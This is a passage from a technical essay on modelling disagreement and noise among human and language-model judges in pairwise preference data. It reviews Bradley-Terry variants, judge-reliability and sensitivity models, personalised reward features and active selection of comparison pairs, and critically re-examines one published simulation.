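Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues to state the conditions under which such choices determine the whole distribution of weights. The answers must vary enough on every criterion, very large weights must be rare enough, and the answers shown to judges must not depend on the judges' preferences. The result also depends on the logistic rule. If every judge liked long answers on half of all days and short answers on the other half, the choices would exactly match those of two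 equal camps, one that always liked long answers and one that always liked short ones. Choices among three answers can therefore reveal types of preference, but showing that each type belongs to different people requires repeated judgements from the same person.

In their experiment, each simulated user had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made a single choice between phrases. The researchers used a method that sorts users into types and trains a model for each type. When users chose between two phrases, the method correctly predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of the preferences of the two opposite types, which is close to guessing. With three phrases, it predicted 58.4% for each. Models trained on plentiful data with the personalities known reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so the method still failed to recover most of what was identifiable in principle.

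Many two-way comparisons from each judge would also reveal that judge's weights. The number needed grows with the number of criteria, so this is impractical for a reward model that uses thousands of features.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the variability of judgements differently in their 2021 book *Noise*. The examples here come from strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*:

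- Level noise is variation in judges' average verdicts. Some courtroom judges give longer sentences for bank robbery than others.
- Pattern noise is variation in how judges respond to particular cases, as when insurance underwriters set different prices for the same policy.
- Occasion noise is variation within one judge, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

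All three sources of noise affect ratings. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to the person's actual performance and the rest is noise.

Comparisons remove level noise. Suppose that judge k's impression of item x is

v(x) + Lₖ + Pₖ(x) + O

where v(x) is the average value across judges, Lₖ is the judge's general severity or generosity, Pₖ(x) is the judge's stable reaction to this item, and O is the effect of the occasion. When the judge compares x with y, the difference between the two impressions is

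v(x) − v(y) + Pₖ(x) − Pₖ(y) + (difference in O)

When a judge compares two items, the judge's severity cancels because it affects both equally, and so does any mood that raises or lowers both impressions by the same amount. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) relies on the same fact when it sets each user's average score to zero, which changes neither the individual rankings nor the combined one. Allowing ties reintroduces something like level noise, because a judge's readiness to call a tie does not cancel.

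### How the quantities match the three sources

Different criteria and different weights both produce pattern noise, which appears in repeated comparisons as persistent disagreement between judges. Poor perception of small differences mostly produces occasion noise, which appears as judges contradicting themselves or, if ties are allowed, declaring ties. But either kind of cause can produce the other kind of noise. A judge who can't read computer code will miss the same bug every time, which makes a failure of perception look like a settled preference. A judge who takes "accurate" to mean error-free on Monday and complete on Thursday will look inconsistent because the criterion changed.

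Inconsistency also doesn't show whether the gap in value was small or the noise was large. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the two still can't be told apart in a model where the amount of noise can differ from prompt to prompt.

It is even harder to tell whether judges use different criteria or give the same criteria different weights, because ignoring a criterion is the same as giving it zero weight. Even if two judges read "accurate" differently, one as free from error and the other as complete, we can treat these as two criteria and say that each judge gives one of them no weight. We can't tell from their overall verdicts which description is right.

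We can tell the three sources apart by asking judges about each criterion separately. Suppose two judges consistently disagree on which of two answers about a tax form, A or B, is better. If both say A is more accurate and B is more concise, they are weighing the same criteria differently. If one says A is more accurate and the other says B is, and both repeat this later, they probably mean different things by "accurate". It is better to ask which answer is more accurate than to ask for a mark out of ten, because marks would again depend on how severe each judge is.

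Asking judges to give a reason for each choice is a cheaper substitute, but it may not reveal much. *Tracing How Annotators Think* recorded whether judges chose an answer for being more helpful, accurate or concise, for being less harmful, or for some other reason. The link between these reasons and agreement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The judges' reading behaviour was more informative. Those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the researchers take as a sign of indecision.

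### A study that would separate them

No single question separates all three sources, but a study could combine several. One possible design uses 40 judges and 50 pairs of answers:

1. Make ten of the pairs by planting one known error in a copy of a good answer. Take the other 40 from ordinary use.
2. Have every judge compare every pair, and keep a record of who gave each verdict. Randomise the order of the answers, and offer separate options for "about equally good" and "can't compare".
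3. Repeat every pair in a newly randomised order, half of them after a week and half after a month. If judges are about equally consistent after both intervals, memory and changing standards are probably not distorting the results much.
4. Ask the same judges which answer in each pair is more accurate, more complete and more concise. Do this after the overall verdicts, so that the list of criteria cannot influence them, and repeat some of these questions too.
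5. Point out the planted errors to judges who did not prefer the correct version, and ask for their overall verdict again.

The last step, pointing out the error, separates judges who missed it from judges who saw it and did not mind. Pointing something out also suggests that it matters, so some judges should instead receive an equally prominent note about a trivial difference.

| Result | Likely source |
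|---|---|
| A judge's verdict changes between repeats | Poor perception, or a near-tie |
| A judge's verdict changes once someone points out the error | Poor perception of a hidden difference |
| Judges consistently disagree about which answer is more accurate | Different readings of a criterion |
| Judges agree on every criterion but consistently prefer different answers overall | Different weights |
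| A judge's overall verdicts are stable, but the listed criteria do not predict them | A criterion missing from the list, or a rule other than a weighted sum |

The statistical model in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) can help with the last row. It gives each person separate weights on an item's measured properties and on a few hidden properties, which it infers from items that many people rank alike. If the hidden properties explain much of the disagreement, the list of criteria is probably incomplete.

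The design needs about 10,000 judgements, or 250 from each person. The total is only 4% of the number of votes in the January 2024 dataset, but each person has to come back several times. Fifty pairs are barely enough to estimate three weights per judge, given Dawes's guideline of 15 to 20 numerical ratings per criterion.

The planted errors also help detect mistakes that the judges share. If nearly all the judges overlook an error, they will agree with one another and with their own earlier verdicts, so both disagreement rates will be close to zero. Only the comparison with a known answer will show that the judges are wrong.

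## How can the estimate allow for differences between judges?

A pooled estimate gives each item a score but includes no numbers to describe the judges. Researchers can allow for differences between judges by estimating one or more numbers for each judge together with the item scores. The simplest models add one number for how reliable each judge is. The most flexible models estimate what each judge cares about, which requires more judgements from each person.

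### A reliability for each judge

Christiano and colleagues assumed that every judge answers at random 10% of the time. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, let this rate differ between judges. In their model, called BBQ, judge r follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

P(judge r prefers i to j) = q × πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) + (1 − q) × 1/2

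This allows for carelessness, which is a source of random error, but not for judges who use different criteria or weights, because it assumes the same item strengths π for every judge.

The fitting procedure gives every judgement a weight, which is the probability that the judge was not flipping a coin. If the current scores give the judge's choice a probability of p, the weight is

qp / (qp + (1 − q)/2)

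Suppose a judge's q is currently 0.8 and the scores give one item a 90% chance of winning. The judgement gets a weight of 0.88 if the judge picks that item and 0.44 if the judge picks the other. The procedure then sets q to the average weight of the judge's choices, adjusted by a prior, and recomputes the scores from the weighted judgements. It repeats both steps until the values barely change.

Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on human judgements of chatbots and of image-compression methods. They resampled the judges thousands of times and counted how often each model's top item matched that of a reference ranking. For the three datasets in the table, the reference was a public leaderboard. Bayes-BT is a Bradley-Terry model with a prior but no judge reliabilities, while Crowd-BT is an older model that estimates them.

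| Judgements | Bayes-BT | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots (HUMAINE, over 100,000 comparisons) | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| Image compression, screened judges | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Image compression, unscreened judges | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

BBQ helped most when nobody had checked the judges' eyesight or screens, and made little difference to the chatbot results. Even with unscreened judges, it raised the overall ranking's Kendall correlation with the reference only slightly, from 0.837 to 0.843. For most of the other datasets, the reference was a ranking fitted to the full data, so those results show stability rather than accuracy. Mabyduck, a company that offers rankings of this kind, employed two of the researchers and paid for the image study.

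### A sensitivity for each judge

A judge may pay attention throughout and still be poor at noticing small differences. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a sensitivity γ that multiplies every gap in latent value:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(vᵢ − vⱼ))

A judge whose sensitivity is zero guesses at random, while a judge with high sensitivity reliably picks the better item even when the gap in value is small. The table compares this model with BBQ. The two kinds of weak judge are almost indistinguishable when the gap is 1, but only the judge with low sensitivity becomes nearly perfect when the gap is large.

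| Gap | Ordinary Bradley-Terry judge | Flips a coin half the time (q = 0.5) | Half as sensitive (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 75% | 95% |

A judge's sensitivity, γ, accounts for the third source of noise, poor perception of small differences. The model still gives all judges the same latent values, so it cannot represent differences in taste. Xu and colleagues note that γ measures how strongly a judge responds to the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is correct.

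Their judges were language models. In one panel, the most sensitive judge had a γ of 3.5 and the least sensitive 0.05, so for a gap of 1 they would choose the better item 97% and 51% of the time. The researchers ran several comparisons with an unweighted Bradley-Terry model:

- Ten language models judged answers from 20 chatbots on Chatbot Arena. The weighted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted one.
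- In a panel of six weaker and two stronger judges, weighting raised the rank correlation with the reference from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference was the weighted model's own fit to the full data, which favours the weighted model.
- In simulations where judges did differ in sensitivity, the unweighted model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true score too rarely. The problem got worse with more data, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates.

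The agreement with human votes is the best evidence for weighting, and two other reported advantages are weaker than they look. The researchers report that weighting moves GPT-4 from third place to first, in line with its reputation at the time. Its score is 0.728 and the runner-up's is 0.725, with intervals of about 0.2 on either side, so this is a near-tie. They also report that weighting makes the intervals 5% narrower on average, but the two fits use different units. The weighted scores span 1.31 and the unweighted scores 1.93, so the weighted intervals are about 40% wider relative to the span of scores.

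### A consensus and a pattern of disagreement

A positive sensitivity can stretch or shrink a judge's gaps, but it cannot make the judge rank two items in the opposite order from everyone else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a term that can. Their model, HJA, gives judge k a separate score for each item i:

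S_k(i) = γ_k μᵢ + u_k zᵢ

The item's consensus score is μᵢ, and γ_k is the judge's sensitivity to it. The numbers zᵢ describe a pattern of disagreement, such as favouring correct code over polished code, and u_k is how far the judge leans towards or against that pattern. The model can include several patterns, each with its own u and z. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts the judge's personal scores for two items into the probability of choosing each.

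Many combinations of μ, γ, u and z would produce the same personal scores. Yu and colleagues therefore impose constraints that leave only one, apart from the sign of each pattern:

- The consensus scores add up to zero across items, and so do the numbers in each pattern. This fixes the zero point.
- The sensitivities average 1 and the leanings average 0 across judges. The consensus is then exactly the average of the judges' personal scores.
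- Each pattern is uncorrelated with the consensus. If a judge merely exaggerates the consensus, the model counts this as sensitivity and not as disagreement.
- Each pattern has a mean square of 1, and the patterns are uncorrelated with one another and differ in strength. This fixes their units and separates them.

The main version also needs each judge's comparisons to link all the items, as an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit does.

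Yu and colleagues give an example with three answers to a coding question. Judge 1 is an expert programmer, and judges 2 and 3 are generalists. All three judges have a sensitivity of 1.

| Answer | Consensus | Expert's departure from it | Expert's score | Each generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but terse | 0 | +1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B: polished, with a fatal bug | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
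| C: incomplete | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

The expert prefers A to B by 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of choosing A. The generalists prefer B by 1.75, so each has only a 15% chance of choosing A. If the three judge equally often, A's share of the choices is

(0.62 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.31

A pooled model ranks the broken program, B, first, and more comparisons only reduce the uncertainty in that ranking. HJA's consensus also ranks B first, because two of the three judges prefer it. But HJA also gives a separate score for the expert, which shows that one judge disagrees systematically. The developers still have to know that the expert is the judge to trust about code.

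HJA can deal with all three sources of noise to some extent. Different criteria and different weights both appear as patterns of disagreement, and the model does not distinguish between the two sources. Differences in perception appear mainly as sensitivity.

The tests on real data again used language models as judges, including on Chatbot Arena, where they replaced the site's human voters. Yu and colleagues hid a fifth of the judgements and predicted them from the rest:

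| Dataset | Pooled Bradley-Terry | Sensitivity only | HJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (10 judges) | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench (20 judges) | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback (20 judges) | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues' own dataset (18 judges) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

In the three public datasets, allowing for disagreement raised accuracy by six to eight points, while allowing for sensitivity alone added almost nothing. This comparison is a little unfair to the sensitivity model. A positive sensitivity changes how confident a prediction is but not which item is predicted to win, so it has little effect on the number of correct predictions.

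HJA offers only limited protection against a biased judge. The researchers added a source that always favoured the lowest-ranked third of the chatbots and supplied about as many comparisons as the whole panel. The rank correlation between HJA's rankings before and after the change was 0.17, 0.23 and 0.62 on the three public datasets, and −0.33 on the fourth. The other two models did worse on those three and about as badly on the fourth.

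### Personal weights over shared features

HJA estimates a score for each item on a fixed list, so it suits a leaderboard but cannot score a new answer. A reward model can do so if it learns shared features of the text and a separate set of weights for each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward that person h gives to answer y as

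r_h(x, y) = w_h1 φ₁(x, y) + w_h2 φ₂(x, y) + …

This is the weighted-sum model from earlier, except that a neural network learns the criteria φ from the comparisons. Nobody has to name them. Training has two stages:

1. Developers fit the features and the weights of all the training judges together, using comparisons labelled with the judge's identity.
2. For a new person, they freeze the features and fit only that person's weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

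The model handles different weights directly, and different criteria as weights of zero. It also includes a sensitivity, because doubling all of a person's weights doubles every gap. (Distributional reward models, by contrast, predict how widely judges will differ over an answer but not who will like it.)

Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind motivate the model with a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell users apart must disappoint nearly half of them. Their main experiment used real prompts and answers from UltraFeedback but simulated users. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as length or the number of adverbs, and always chose the answer with the higher total score across these properties. After seeing ten choices by a new user, the model predicted that user's other preferences correctly about 70%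 of the time. With 30 choices, it clearly beat a single reward model shared by all users.

One of their baselines shows why the judges' identities matter in the first stage. The researchers trained a reward model on pooled data and then refitted only its last layer for each new user, but this did no better than the shared model. If half the judges like long answers and half dislike them, training on pooled data does little to make the model represent length, and refitting the last layer cannot add the missing feature. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two large language models from 2024, did no better than chance when given ten of a user's choices in the prompt, although the test used an unusual kind of taste, based on the number of adverbs.

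The researchers then used eight or ten existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of people. They kept only the pairs on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority. Given 50 examples from a stand-in not used in training, the personal model matched or beat the shared one in most cases. Neither experiment tested the method on individual people.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same structure. Its network produces several basic rewards for each answer, and each user's reward is a weighted average of them. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, which leaves fewer ways to fit a new user's choices, but the model has no separate term for sensitivity. *LoRe* reports better predictions on several preference datasets, including for users not in the training data.

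Other methods vary the same idea. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) adjusts the reward model's parameters for each person, with one matrix common to everyone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a new person's reward from a few examples. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe and analyses common and diverging preferences separately. All of them assume that a few hidden factors account for most of the variation in people's preferences, an assumption that *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) states explicitly.

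### When a minority looks careless

A model that allows only for reliability has one explanation for a judge who disagrees with the others, which is that the judge was guessing. Suppose that the consensus is certain about every pair. A judge who flips a coin with probability 1 − q then agrees with it at a rate of (1 + q)/2, so the model in effect estimates

q = 2 × (rate of agreement) − 1

A judge who guesses half the time agrees with the majority on 75% of pairs and gets a q of 0.5. A careful judge who agrees with the majority on three-quarters of the pairs and consistently disagrees on the rest gets the same q. Asking each judge the same questions again would distinguish them, but BBQ does not use repeats in this way. It estimates a judge's reliability from their agreement with the scores, and that reliability then affects how much the judge influences the scores.

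This loop can remove a minority almost completely. In the earlier tax example, 60% of judges favoured the complete answer, B, and 40% the error-free answer, A, each picking their favourite 90% of the time. Suppose one chatbot writes answers like A, another writes answers like B, and every judge compares them on many tax questions. If the scores give the majority's favourite a 90% chance of winning and a minority judge's q starts at 0.8, the next three rounds reduce that q to 0.49, 0.21 and 0.08 (leaving out the prior). The table shows each method's result with unlimited data, taking the majority's q to be 1.

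| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | B ahead by 0.32 |
| Reliability for each judge | B ahead by 2.20 |
| HJA's consensus | B ahead by 0.44 |
| The developers' intended standard | A ahead by 2.20 |

Estimating judges' reliabilities makes the result worse here. The pooled model left the two chatbots close together, but BBQ's scores would reflect the majority's opinion as if everyone held it. A model that allowed only positive sensitivities would do the same by giving the minority a sensitivity near zero. If it also allowed negative ones, it would count the minority's votes for A as evidence for B. Yu and colleagues allow negative values, and suggest that a judge who has one "may be malicious".

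HJA's consensus avoids this because it is a plain average of the judges' personal scores, with no penalty for dissent. Judges still do not have exactly equal influence, because a more consistent judge has larger gaps between scores and so moves the average further.

Aczel and colleagues found that the model gave higher reliabilities to judges who agreed more with the final ranking, with a correlation of 0.72 across 62 unscreened judges. They take this as a sign that the model identifies reliable judges, but it would produce the same correlation if the judges with low reliabilities had different tastes. Some judges agreed with the majority less than half the time. Carelessness alone does not explain this well, because a judge who guesses should agree about half the time. Chance could account for some of these cases, since the crowdsourced judges made fewer than 40 comparisons each, and about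 4% of guessers would agree on 14 or fewer out of 40. A judge who stayed below half over several hundred comparisons would almost certainly be applying a different standard or misreading the instructions.

Giving less weight to judges who disagree with the others is easier to defend when the judges are all looking for the same thing, such as visible damage in a compressed photograph. Judges of chatbot answers often want different things, so developers would need some evidence of carelessness other than disagreement, such as judges contradicting themselves when a question is repeated or missing errors that were planted in the answers.

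A judge's estimated sensitivity also depends on the other judges on the panel. In two of Yu and colleagues' datasets, the language model Llama 4 Scout's judgements looked like pure noise. After the researchers removed one other judge with strong and unusual preferences, Llama 4 Scout turned out to be moderately sensitive.

Models with personal weights can treat dissent as a difference in preference rather than as carelessness, but they can still miss what a minority cares about. If only a few training judges care about a property, a feature for it barely improves the fit to the training data, so the network may not learn one. If developers then freeze the features, the model cannot represent the preference of a new user who cares about that property, however many examples the user supplies.

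### How much each judge has to contribute

The more a model allows judges to differ, the more easily it can fit random errors as if they were differences in taste. Barreto and colleagues' preferred version has 32 features, so each judge has 32 weights. Unless developers limit the size of the weights or stop the fitting early, these can usually reproduce any 30 choices exactly. Even if a judge made those choices by flipping a coin, the fitted weights would look like strong personal preferences.

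The figure of 30 choices is optimistic because their simulated users never made a mistake. The ChatGPT users described earlier seemed to pick the answer they truly preferred only about 80% of the time. Errors at that rate shrink the signal in each choice to 60% of its size, so developers would need roughly 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many choices, or about 80.

The usual protection is to pull each judge's estimate towards the group average, and to pull harder when there is less evidence. Take a single gap between two items. Suppose that judges' true gaps vary around the average with a standard deviation of s, and that one judge has compared the two items n times. For closely matched items, the estimate from that judge's choices alone has a variance of about 4/n. The best compromise then gives the judge's own record a weight of

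s² / (s² + 4/n)

and gives the rest to the group average.

| Comparisons by the judge | Judges differ a lot (s = 1) | Judges nearly agree (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 6% |
| 30 | 88% | 40% |
| 300 | 99% | 87% |

When judges nearly agree, the group average is a much better guide to a person's judgements than that person's first few choices. Barreto and colleagues use a general bound on prediction errors to reach a similar conclusion, that a shared model is often better when users agree. The bound also shows that more examples from the same training judges cannot remove all of the error, because some uncertainty about the rest of the population remains.

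Language models can easily supply enough judgements to estimate each judge's reliability. Each judge made about 1,000 comparisons in Yu and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data and nearly 500 in their MT-Bench data. The voters in the January 2024 dataset averaged fewer than three comparisons each, which is too few to estimate even one reliability per person. Aczel and colleagues found that BBQ did no better than the model without reliabilities when there were few judges or when each judge made few comparisons.

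Developers can check a personal model by testing it on choices that the same person made but the model has not seen. If the model has only fitted random errors, it will predict these choices no better than the shared model does. The test choices should come from a later session, because choices from one sitting may all reflect the same mood or misreading of the instructions, which a personal model could learn instead of a lasting preference.

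## How should a limited number of judgements be spent?

Developers can pay for only a limited number of judgements, and some comparisons are much more informative than others. They can choose which pairs to show, whether to ask for comparisons or ratings, and how many judges see each pair. The best choices depend on how judges make mistakes and whether they disagree.

### How much one comparison reveals

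Suppose that a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and picks the better of two items with probability p. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is 1 − p if the better item wins and −p if it loses. The average squared slope is called the Fisher information, and it measures how precisely one observation pins down the gap:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The information that one comparison provides about the gap between two items is 0.25 when the items are equal and 0.045 when the gap is 3. It therefore takes between five and six comparisons at a gap of 3 to learn as much about the gap as one comparison of equal items provides.

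The result depends on the shape of the curve. If P(d) is the chance of picking the better item at a gap of d, and P′(d) is the slope of that curve, the general formula is

information = P′(d)² / [P(d)(1 − P(d))]

Under a hard threshold, judges choose at random when the gap between two items is too small to see. The curve relating the gap to the probability of choosing the better item is flat there, so its slope and the information are both zero at a tie. The curve is also flat well above the threshold, where judges are always right, so all the information comes from pairs whose gap is near the threshold.

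The table compares a Bradley-Terry judge with a judge whose threshold is slightly blurred. Both pick the better item 75% of the time at a gap of 0.5.

| Gap | Bradley-Terry: correct | Information | Blurred threshold: correct | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.21 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 63% | 1.12 | 54% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.91 | 75% | 8.3 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.61 | 98% | 2.2 |

If developers don't know which kind of judge they have, pairs whose values are about one just-noticeable difference apart are a safe choice. At that gap, a Bradley-Terry judge still provides three-quarters of the maximum information, and a threshold judge provides close to the maximum.

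The value of a comparison also depends on how uncertain the estimated gap between the two items is. For two equal items in the Bradley-Terry model, if the variance of the estimated gap is 1, one more comparison reduces it to about 0.8. After 1,000 comparisons the variance is about 0.004, and one more reduces it by only 0.1%, although the information per comparison, p(1 − p), is still 0.25.

### Questions that judges can answer

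In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied robots that learn a person's preferences by showing two movements and asking which is better. A popular method at the time asked the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses about those preferences. The researchers proved that no question scores higher by this standard than a choice between two identical movements, because nobody can predict the answer.

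They replaced this standard with information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about which option the judge will pick − the judge's own average uncertainty

For example, suppose a judge is equally likely to prefer long answers or short ones. We measure uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss counts as 1. If two answers have the same length, the choice is a coin toss for either kind of judge, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If their lengths are very different, the choice is just as hard to predict in advance. But if each kind of judge picks the preferred length 95% of the time, the judge's own uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, and the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

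In simulations of four robot tasks, the new method learned preferences faster than the old one, with or without an "about equal" option that follows Rao and Kupper's tie rule. The researchers also tested both methods with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot, asking each person 15 questions from each method. Participants found the new method's questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the movement that the robot learned from those questions.

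The researchers also derive a rule to stop once the best remaining question costs more than its information is worth. How well both rules work depends on how accurately the assumed model describes the judge's choices. If the model overestimates how well people see small differences, the chosen questions will be too hard.

### Choosing pairs for a reward model

A reward model learns how much each feature of an answer counts, so the best pairs for training it may differ from the best pairs for measuring a single gap. Suppose that two answers differ only in length, by an amount x, and that the unknown is the weight β that judges give to length. The information about β is

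x² p(1 − p)

If the answers differ by one word, the choice is nearly a coin toss, but the length difference x is so small that the comparison gives almost no information about β. Information increases with x until βx = 2.4, where judges pick the favoured length 92% of the time, and then falls because the choice becomes too predictable. The best pair here is therefore far from a tie. When answers differ in several ways, a near-tie can also be informative. For example, a close choice between an accurate but long answer and a concise but wrong one shows how judges trade accuracy against brevity.

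Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the same formula to the features in a neural network's last layer. They recommend D-optimal design, which selects the batch of pairs that most reduces the joint uncertainty about all the weights. They report that D-optimal designs performed best and most consistently of the eight selection rules they compared on two datasets and three language models. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes an alternative, A-optimal design, which selects pairs to keep the error in each separate score small.

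They also found that reward models learned more efficiently when the data included comparisons between answers to different prompts. These comparisons give the scores for different prompts a common zero point, but people may struggle to say whether an answer about tax is better than an answer about a sick child.

A design that doesn't use the judges' choices can run out of useful pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested several rules for choosing pairs on HH-RLHF, in batches of 50. A D-optimal design fixed in advance did well early and then stalled, while a rule that also used the model's current uncertainty kept improving. These methods treat a neural network as approximately linear, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that researchers have not fully studied how accurate that approximation is.

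### The Dublin simulation

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos asked how well different ways of choosing pairs recover latent values from few comparisons. They simulated 100 items, with normally distributed true values (mean 1,000, standard deviation 200) and the tie rule described earlier, under which equal items tie a third of the time. The text divides the remaining probability between the two items according to an Elo-style formula. The researchers then measured the correlation between the estimated and true values for eight methods:

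- Bradley-Terry fits scores to randomly chosen pairs.
- Borda-RND counts each item's wins in random pairs, while Borda-Copeland counts wins after comparing all 4,950 pairs.
- Elo-RND and Elo-Copeland use the same two sets of pairs but update Elo ratings.
- The Swiss tournament, borrowed from chess, pairs items with similar ratings in each round and then updates the ratings.
- Elo-RND+Swiss uses half its budget on random pairs and half on Swiss rounds.
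- Swiss InfoGain, the researchers' own method, picks the pairs with the highest p(1 − p).

In the first experiment, two methods compared all pairs and reached a correlation of around 0.96. The other methods had about 550 comparisons each. Bradley-Terry did best among those that used random pairs, but both full Swiss methods beat it. The researchers report that Swiss InfoGain outperformed even the all-pairs methods while using a ninth of the data.

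The second experiment covered budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, with 100 random repetitions. Swiss InfoGain stopped by itself after slightly fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Borda-Copeland needed more than 15,000 to clearly outperform it, and Bradley-Terry more than 17,500, so the researchers report that Swiss InfoGain used 83% and 86% fewer comparisons, respectively. They recommend Swiss InfoGain for small and medium budgets and Borda-Copeland for very large ones. Bradley-Terry needed about 20,000 comparisons to match Borda-Copeland.

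### Problems with the Dublin results

It is unclear how often the simulated judges made mistakes. Neither Elo's formula nor the printed version, which has e in place of 10, gives all the percentages that the researchers quote. Most of their printed algorithms refer to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. If the code applied that formula to values with a standard deviation of 200, judges would pick the better item 99.995% of the time even when two items differed by only 10 points.

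| Gap in points | Quoted in the text | Elo's formula (10) | Printed formula (e) | Bradley-Terry on raw values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 64% | 56% | 100% |
| 200 | 72% | 76% | 62% | 100% |
| 400 | about 90% | 91% | 73% | 100% |

I would not expect the printed formula to produce Borda-Copeland's result of 0.96, because that curve and the tie rule together imply a correlation of about 0.92, compared with 0.97 or 0.98 for the other two curves.

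The researchers also say that badly matched items tie more often than the weaker one wins. This never happens with the printed formula, and with Elo's it happens only at gaps above about 1,450 points, more than five times the typical gap. Both clues suggest that the code used a different curve from the printed one.

The number of comparisons behind the main result is also uncertain. The claim of nine times less data is based on about 550 comparisons, but Swiss InfoGain gets nearly 2,500 in the second experiment. As printed, the algorithm has no cutoff for uninformative pairs, so it would compare all 4,950 pairs in every round.

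A rough calculation shows that 550 comparisons are too few if judges follow Elo's curve. Each item then takes part in 11 comparisons. One comparison provides at most 0.000018 units of information per squared point, counting what ties reveal, so 11 provide about 0.000198. The known spread of the true values adds 1/200², or 0.000025. The average squared error is therefore at least 1/0.000223, or about 4,500, while the variance of the true values is 40,000. On average, the correlation can be no higher than about

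√(1 − 4,500/40,000) = 0.94

The printed formula gives a slightly lower limit. Swiss InfoGain could have exceeded 0.96 only with more comparisons or with judges who made fewer mistakes. With 2,500 comparisons, the limit rises to 0.99. The published code should show the curve and the number of comparisons used.

The Bradley-Terry baseline may not have had a fair test at small budgets. The printed algorithm starts every score at zero and takes only 20 steps, each 0.01 times the slope. An item with 11 comparisons moves roughly 43% of the way to its best-fitting score, and an item with five moves about 22%. Rescaling the scores afterwards cannot correct this difference. Stopping early might also help, because it leaves poorly measured items closer to the average, as a prior does. Running the fit until the scores stop changing, with and without a prior, would show whether stopping early helped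 or hurt overall. By 4,950 comparisons the fit is over 99% complete, so stopping early doesn't explain why Bradley-Terry still trailed at larger budgets.

The new pairing rule's advantage also needs explaining, because the ordinary Swiss tournament already pairs items with similar ratings. The new rule ranks pairs by p(1 − p), which depends only on the gap between two ratings and falls as the gap grows, so this is the same as ranking them by closeness. Swiss InfoGain may do better because it can pair items from different score groups, or because it makes more comparisons. Fitting the same Bradley-Terry model to an equal number of comparisons from each method would separate the effect of the pairing from the effect of the scoring.

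Finally, the simulated judges all share the same latent values, so their judgements differ only through random error. The simulation could be repeated with several groups of judges whose latent values differ, measuring how well each method's estimates correlate with the average value across groups. This would show whether the methods keep the same ranking when judges disagree.

### When pairing close items helps

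An independent simulation gives more limited support for adaptive pairing. Webb and Picinali compared six procedures on sets of 8, 16 and 32 simulated sounds, and reversed between 10% and 40% of the verdicts at random. They scored every procedure with a Bradley-Terry fit, so differences in the results come only from the choice of pairs. A Bayesian method based on information gain gave the most accurate scores overall. Their own method, which pairs sounds with similar Elo ratings while keeping all of them connected, gave the best rankings. The Swiss tournament did well with 16 or more sounds, but repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs. When the verdicts were very noisy, the simpler sorting methods could beat the Bayesian one, possibly because the noise made its predictions of information gain misleading.

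When judges compare only neighbouring items in a list, errors add up along the list. With 100 items of nearly equal quality and 9,900 comparisons, each of the 99 neighbouring pairs gets 100 comparisons, and the estimated gap between the two items has a standard error of 0.2. The gap between the first and last items is the sum of these 99 gaps, so its standard error is 0.2 × √99, or about 2. If judges instead compare each of the 4,950 possible pairs twice, the standard error of the gap between any two items is about 0.2.

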